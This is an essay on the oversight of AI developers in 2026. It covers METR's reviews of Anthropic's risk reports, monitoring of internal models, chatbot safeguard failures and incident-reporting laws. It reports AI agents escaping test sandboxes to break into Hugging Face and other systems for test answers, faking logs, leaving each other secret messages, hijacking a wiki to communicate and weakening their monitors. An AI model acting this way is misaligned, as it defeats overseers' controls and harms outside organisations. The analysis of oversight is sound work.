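METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, three of its researchers reviewed the part of the August report about *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of misalignment causing a catastrophe was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

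Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are about what the models are inclined to do, such as the claim that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic uses weaker wording for the two claims about safeguards. If a model were misaligned everywhere and nobody knew, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

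A reviewer would understandably rely on the claim about ability, because a model that can't carry out a long secret plan will fail even if every monitor is switched off. Evidence about inclination comes largely from tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Evidence about the safeguards comes largely from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the models. Much of that monitoring consists of reviewing transcripts after the event, so it can help undo damage but can't prevent irreversible harm.

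Every new model weakens a safety argument based on limited ability, and the report itself warns that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. At some point developers will have to rely on the safeguards instead, and the review gives reasons to doubt that the safeguards are strong enough for that now. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who carefully read all 186 pages would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

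The review was light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. That reflects well on Anthropic, since the conclusion about monitoring was unwelcome. Still, readers can't learn much from a review that a company was free to suppress unless they also know whether it has suppressed others.

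### What closer inspection found

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the arrangement, which began in October 2026. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts.

The first results came in November and concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the danger from Anthropic's July models was low. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, the threshold doesn't oblige anyone to act.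 The disagreement arose partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

METR had been harsher about the February report, finding that the evidence in its section on automated research did not adequately support the conclusion. METR objected to the use of a staff survey, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR wrote one version of its review for the text as it stood in April and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Outside criticism can evidently improve a risk report, even when the critic has no power to reject the report.

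Preparing for an inspection can expose failures too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The tests were meant to be isolated, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had configured it wrongly and they were online. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude read the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The wider search found the same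 four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The wider search caught all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. If a search catches each incident with probability *s*, it will catch all four with probability *s*⁴, which stays above 5% until *s* falls below about 47%. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents. It may be even less informative because all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, and the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting fictional incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and checking how many the search finds.

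In a pilot exercise, OpenAI let METR attack its internal monitoring to see what would get past it. METR found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This kind of test provides much stronger evidence than a description of the monitor. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

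### Three safeguards that met the public

Most people will never use a company's internal models, so the safeguards that affect them are the ones on products such as ChatGPT. Outsiders can partly check these safeguards themselves, since anyone can type in a question.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that long conversations could weaken ChatGPT's safety training. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI identified this weakness itself, but it published the statement on the day that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company. Raine had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

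According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and nobody stepped in. If so, the company had an indicator of risk but no trigger for acting on it. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That would show that one safeguard was operating at least some of the time, but not that the suggestions had any effect. Their repetition suggests that the earlier ones had not.

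OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October it reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in a new test of difficult long conversations, a kind of test that had been missing. It also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With some 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Few developers publish anything this close to a count of the cases their safeguards need to handle. The test's failure rate can't be applied directly to those 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, but with that many people a failure rate of a few per cent would matter.

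The safeguard on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed more clearly. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok to undress people in photographs. In mid-January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented.

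| Test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| Late January 2026 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The drop between the two rounds could easily be chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images, so the new measures seem to have had some effect where public attention was focused. Competing chatbots refused the same requests. When Reuters asked xAI for an explanation, the company sent its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The test needed 98 requests and a few volunteers, and xAI could have run it before making the announcement.

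The third gap concerns accuracy. Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

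That is a fair objection to a test of the Claude website, and testers should use the product that voters use. But the nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website, which suggests that the missing safeguards were not the main cause, or that they don't help much when they are on. If Anthropic is right, someone who asks about polling places through another company's app may also be getting Claude without those safeguards, and has no way to tell.

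Tests like these are cheap and independent, but the testers choose the questions, so Grok's 67% is not its failure rate among ordinary users. Outsiders also see only the reply. They can't tell whether a filter was missing, failed to catch the problem, or had been switched off for that interface, and each of these needs a different remedy.

### What an auditor would need to see

Answering that kind of question requires someone independent to look inside the company. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer allows more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Readers may not learn whether someone softened or left out a bad result.

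Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to models' inner workings, the training process, the company's staff, and records of its decisions and use of computing power. How much access auditors get would depend on how much assurance the audit is meant to give. The lowest of the paper's four assurance levels matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, where auditors rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, because a company could otherwise choose tests it will pass.

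Applied to the filter on the chatbot for teenagers, this would mean seeing at least:

- configuration records for every product and interface, to establish where the filter actually runs;
- a random sample of real conversations, drawn by the auditor;
- all the test results, including the ones that the company did not put in its report to the executives;
- a log of changes to the model and the filter, with the tests that followed each change;
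- the record of the decision to release, and the people who made it.

The auditor would also need permission to attack the filter. The first of these items would have answered Anthropic's question about its developer interface and might have exposed the eleven-month classifier gap.

Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with an extra review after a major release or a serious incident. They propose automated monitoring for things that change from day to day, such as software settings.

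METR has already had some of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside their developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff examine internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. So it is feasible, at least for a month and with willing companies. Whether an evaluator can stay independent while working with a company's internal systems almost like an employee is a different matter. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to a job at a developer, or the other way round. (Many of them work at organisations that would do such audits or already do, METR included, so they have an interest in the idea, as well as more experience of it than anybody else.)

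Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Accountants can check a company's accounts because everyone agrees what a profit is, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standard safety claims that anybody could cleanly verify or refute. She also argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have been trained to do well on the test. If experts have to rely on judgment, she would prefer the evidence to be public so that others can dispute it.

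Her objection is strong when applied to the hidden goals a future model might have, but much weaker when applied to ordinary safeguards. Whether a filter runs on every interface and how often it misses a given kind of request are factual questions with definite answers. An auditor could start with those questions while researchers work on the rest.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons for not publishing everything. Details of how a model was trained are very valuable to competitors, and some people who worry about the pace of AI also have reason to keep them secret. Anthropic said it redacted METR's work in November because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. A precise account of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it, and could end up in the training data of the models the monitor is supposed to watch.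 Publishing real conversations could also expose users' secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public get a summary or a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full version.

When outside reviewers rely on confidential evidence, the public has to take the important part on trust. METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much of the conclusion rests on METR's word, though it doesn't let them check the conclusion itself. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful.

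A company should probably not disclose how its filter works, or which requests get past it, until it has fixed the problem. Secrecy is harder to justify for the share of sampled conversations in which the filter failed last month, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a better model, and an attacker would learn little beyond the fact that attacks sometimes work.

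## Do incident reports reveal failed safeguards?

AI developers can keep most of the evidence about their safeguards confidential, but a growing number of laws require them to report serious incidents to an authority. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. A report can show officials that a safeguard they assumed was working had failed, even if nobody was monitoring it. But these laws mainly cover failures that have already caused serious harm, and few of the best-known incidents of 2026 clearly caused such harm.

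### Who has to report what

| | EU: Article 73 | EU: Article 55 and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Serious incidents", which under the Code include cybersecurity breaches | Death, injury or catastrophic damage, or some kinds of deception by a model | Same definition as California |
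| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | The EU's AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
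| Near misses | No | Unclear | Only some kinds of deception | Only some kinds of deception |
| Internal testing | Generally no | Disputed for unreleased models | Yes, if the incident meets the definition | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |

Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's main high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Its definition of a reportable incident is broad in that it covers harm an AI system causes only indirectly, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. If a hiring tool unlawfully ranks women lower and a recruiter follows the ranking, the provider may have to report it. If the recruiter notices and corrects the ranking, there is no harm and no report, although the tool failed in the same way. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that companies have criticised the definition for leaving many terms vague or undefined.

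California requires reports of "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, reproduces the four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means over 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
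- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can cover a near miss. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

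New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act copies several of California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that a developer must report whenever it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and that fees on developers fund the new office.

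### The Hugging Face breach in California

Hugging Face is a public platform for AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure what the models could do, so the isolation was the main safeguard, and it failed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

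At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already tested the breach against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four categories require serious harm or injury, which nobody had reported. Deception was the only one left, and it has three parts:

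| What the law requires | Arguments about the breach |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably yes, because OpenAI was testing hacking on set tasks and had not planned an attack on a real company |
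| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hardest to prove, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

As worded, California's AI law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as excluding this kind of evaluation altogether.

The evidence on deception became much stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. Snow had spoken more than two weeks before the report, but the state did not publicly change its position after it came out. A spokesperson for the emergency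 office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The law's requirement of catastrophic risk could still justify that answer.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a larger danger, until they have the information a report is supposed to provide. Under the present definition, the developer has to settle both questions before it has to report anything to the state.

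A mandatory report would also have added little to OpenAI's voluntary announcement on 21 July, which already covered most of what California requires: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York will require the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A similar breach in 2027 would therefore lead to the same argument, with a shorter reporting deadline.

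OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### Did EU law require OpenAI to report the breach?

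OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Whether it had to is less certain, for two reasons.

One concerns the model. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company could therefore argue that a model it has never released creates no duty to report, whatever the model does. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that it never released.

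The argument doesn't fully settle this case, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting companies' duties under the Act. The Code's commitment on serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That supports reporting incidents that occur in testing, but a voluntary code can't make the Act apply to models outside its scope.

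The other reason is that the Hugging Face breach did not kill or injure anyone, and it probably did not seriously damage property or disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The Code also includes them and gives companies five days to report such a breach.

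Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that the duty may not cover future ones. That seems right for a company that had signed the Code and whose released model was involved. The case for a duty would be much weaker if a company that had not signed lost control of a single unreleased model.

The notice did lead the AI Office to ask further questions. It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office asked, among other things, about the safeguard itself, namely whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office has had enforcement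 powers since August 2026, and a company that gives it incomplete information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's other incidents show how much still depends on how the company interprets the law. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

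### Late discoveries and late notices

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. This suggests that the company took about two months to notice the breach. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

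Anthropic took about as long to find a different incident but reported it more quickly. In July, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

OpenAI's delay in Australia would have violated a 15-day deadline like California's, if the incident had qualified, but Anthropic's in Philadelphia probably would not have. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can take months to notice a failure and still report it on time. A shorter deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, does not solve this problem. Governments would also have to set detection standards, such as requiring companies to review a model's activity within a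 fixed number of days after each test.

An urgent report sent to a public inbox is of little use if nobody there is expecting it. The European and American laws name an office to receive reports, but a developer whose model breaks into a system in another country may have no designated contact there.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its AI has broken out of a test. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it assigned a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for disclosing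 them.

The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anybody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would very likely meet this definition, which doesn't require injury or catastrophic risk. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves mainly because an attacker manipulated it.

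Under the guidance, developers should also share near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. This is narrower than the usual definition, a safeguard failure without serious harm, which would include many control incidents. They should preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent can't alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

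This describes a useful report better than any of the laws does, but companies are free to ignore it. The task force said "must", but officials were still designing the process in early November, and Hoefer mentions no penalty for not reporting. The developers' private arrangements are hard to judge from outside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

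### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written by Zaheed Kara and published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, proposes ways to close these gaps. The table lists each recommendation alongside something from 2026 that it might have changed.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, well before the July breach |
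| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | There would be no dispute about unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face investigation |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it before OpenAI said whose it was |
| Specify what data developers must keep | The agents had faked some of their logs |
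| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI took a month to tell Australia |
| Require repair plans, check them, and share the lessons | Other developers could have looked for similar failures sooner |

The independent investigation matters most for learning about safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the relevant safeguards were. As a result, the most closely studied AI incident of the year produced a detailed account of what the agents did but much less information about why OpenAI's controls failed to stop them. Outsiders also can't tell from that account what OpenAI should have done about the warning signs in May.

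Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that one report can reveal several failed safeguards if it gives other companies enough detail to know what to search for.

### Would near misses swamp the regulator?

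Incident reports could reveal failed safeguards if the law required a separate report for each failure. But the chatbot filter in the earlier example would produce 182,500 reports a year even if it worked as promised, and nobody would learn anything from reading them one at a time.

A regulator could instead ask companies for a monthly count of failures that happen constantly, such as a filter missing a harmful reply, along with the number of uses. For rare failures that matter individually, such as an agent leaving its test environment, companies would describe each case. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar, with periodic reports for most events and, for urgent ones, a quick notice followed by a fuller account. They also want regulators to be able to change the list of reportable events, so that companies can stop reporting a kind of event once everybody understands it.

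The number of individual reports might then be manageable. A summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful incidents. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for AI. If it did, and AI agents caused 20 harmful incidents a year, there would be about 6,000 near misses. Three or four people could read them all at an hour each, though they could not investigate many.

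NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. Staff screen the reports and pass on warnings about recurring hazards. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

### Candour and legal exposure

A good incident report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the report short, or to decide that the incident did not qualify for reporting.

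A *safe harbour* reduces that risk by protecting people who report from some legal consequences. The best-known model is again in aviation, where a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed that regulators give AI developers similar protection from liability for what they disclose.

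A company could use the safe harbour to escape responsibility for carelessness. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, and it would be wrong for a prompt report in July to prevent Hugging Face from recovering its losses. A narrower safe harbour could stop regulators from fining a company for what it reports promptly and in full, while leaving victims free to sue with evidence from other sources. GovAI recommends only pilot schemes, which seems sensible because nobody has shown that AI companies would report more if they had this protection.

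Fear of legal consequences may not be the main cause of delay. OpenAI said it stayed silent in Australia because it wanted to finish investigating. Letting companies send an incomplete first report would help reduce such delays with almost no downside, and both Article 73 and SB 53 already allow this. The European Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

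Companies that disclose incidents also risk their reputations. When KQED covered the Hugging Face breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. They may just have been the most open companies, but a reader could easily conclude that they were the most careless. Mandatory reporting would reduce this unfairness because other companies would have to disclose their incidents too.

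### Who gets to read the reports?

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. State officials may pass them to lawmakers or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly summary without company names. If officials apply the definition as they did to Hugging Face, the first summary could be almost empty even after a year with many incidents, and a reader who didn't know the definition might conclude that there had been few.

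Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report might describe a weakness that other attackers could use before anyone has fixed it. But anonymous summaries are less useful for AI than for aviation. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a summary with enough detail to be useful may identify the company. It would be better to share full reports in confidence with other developers and qualified researchers, then publish them once the company has fixed the weakness.

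The officials who receive reports must also understand them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if information stays in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. They think states will need outside auditors and the federal government will have to handle threats to national security. The AI Office seems to take the reports it receives seriously. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of OpenAI's filing on the German wiki that "Incident reports are not just a tick-box". New York's office will have its own funding from developers, which should help it hire specialists.

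### Failures that nobody notices

All of these proposals concern what happens once somebody knows about a failure. Before a report can reach an authority, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI, recognise it as reportable, and file the report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people notice 40 of every 100 harmful failures, trace 20 of those to the AI, recognise 10 of those as reportable, and report 8. A perfect safe harbour, which persuaded people to report every failure they recognised as reportable, would raise the number of reports to 10. Noticing twice as many failures would raise it to 16, if the other proportions stayed the same.

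Hospital incident reports can miss most harmful events. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared harmful events that doctors had identified in patients' records with the hospitals' own incident reports. All the hospitals had reporting systems, but these had captured only about 14% of the events. The most common reason, which applied to 62% of the events, was that staff had not thought of what happened as something to report, even though they were trained and saw the patient directly. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

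AI failures are often harder to recognise than a fall or an infection. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. Wrong predictions by medical AI are also hard to recognise, whereas a car crash is obvious to everyone involved. The German wiki, with about 18,000 posts by AI agents, was public on the internet for two months, and outside researchers found it.

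Incident reports can also miss failures in open models. Matias and Zhang point out that when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer can't see what it does and has nothing to report. They want duties along the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI agents. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Such deception would make even a conscientious developer's report less trustworthy.

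Near-miss reporting helps only with failures that somebody detects. No reporting law could have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters while the company did not know about it.

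## Do sunset clauses force a second look?

A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date even if nobody has noticed that a safeguard failed, whereas an ordinary approval stays in force until someone shows that it was a mistake. Supporters of a permission with a sunset clause must persuade the legislature to renew it, and they know years in advance when they will need their evidence.

Reporting duties without a sunset date are easy to neglect. French law required the government to report to the data protection authority, CNIL, on local video surveillance commissions. According to the record of a 2023 committee debate in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, nobody had written that report since 2013. The bill under debate included a provision to abolish the duty.

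### How renewals tend to go

Some legislatures build a thorough review around the expiry date. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes how Texas reviews its state agencies in rotation. Each agency evaluates itself, the staff of a Sunset Advisory Commission independently analyse its performance, costs and necessity, and the commission holds public hearings.

Other sunset clauses contain little more than a date. Governments used many of them in emergency laws during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* says their success depends heavily on the review. But the foundation warns that legislators may give a renewal debate little time, attend in small numbers and receive poor information. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which covers American states, finds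 that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, whose abstract appears on Election Law Blog, says there are few empirical studies of how legislatures use temporary laws in practice.

Sunset clauses may also make laws easier to enact, partly by helping opposing parties compromise, according to an argument mentioned in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). If that is right, the sunset clause is an assumed safeguard too, because a legislature that expects to take a proper second look may approve a law it would otherwise have refused.

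Experimental laws are also temporary, but they are meant to help lawmakers learn from the result. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) argues that poor design often prevents this. Without a proper comparison, officials can't tell whether the new rule or some other change caused a result, and a trial in an unusual setting may reveal little about ordinary ones.

### Europe's temporary permission to scan messages

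Some email and messaging companies scan users' messages for images of child sexual abuse and for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. They find known images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a *hash*, with a database of hashes of known illegal images. They use AI classifiers to find new images and suspicious conversations. In December 2020 a change in EU law brought these services under strict confidentiality rules that did not clearly allow voluntary scanning. Regulation 2021/1232 gave the companies a temporary exemption while legislators worked on a permanent law.

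The exemption required the companies to use technology that kept errors as low as possible, provide human oversight and let users complain. They also had to report each year how often each technology wrongly flagged material. The exemption therefore rested on the assumption that the scanning makes few mistakes, and the reported error rates were a way to check it.

The exemption was due to end in August 2024. An evaluation in December 2023 had found large gaps in the data and figures that were hard to compare. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves extension of temporary measures* (2024) reports that legislators still extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, because they had not agreed on the permanent law. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the extension added reporting rules that required a standard form and were meant to produce comparable statistics.

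The second evaluation, the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), came out that November. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo had submitted reports, but none had used the form. They said it had arrived too late in the reporting period. The Commission had taken about seven months to issue it, leaving nine weeks before the reports for 2024 were due. The delay reasonably excuses missing records that nobody had known to keep, but it is a weak reason for not filling in the form at all.

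None of the five gave the separate error rates for each technology that the law required. Only LinkedIn and Microsoft said how much material they had scanned, and Microsoft gave only worldwide totals.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 | Rough rate based on successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm | 1.14% | 0.54% | 1.6%, then 3.8% |
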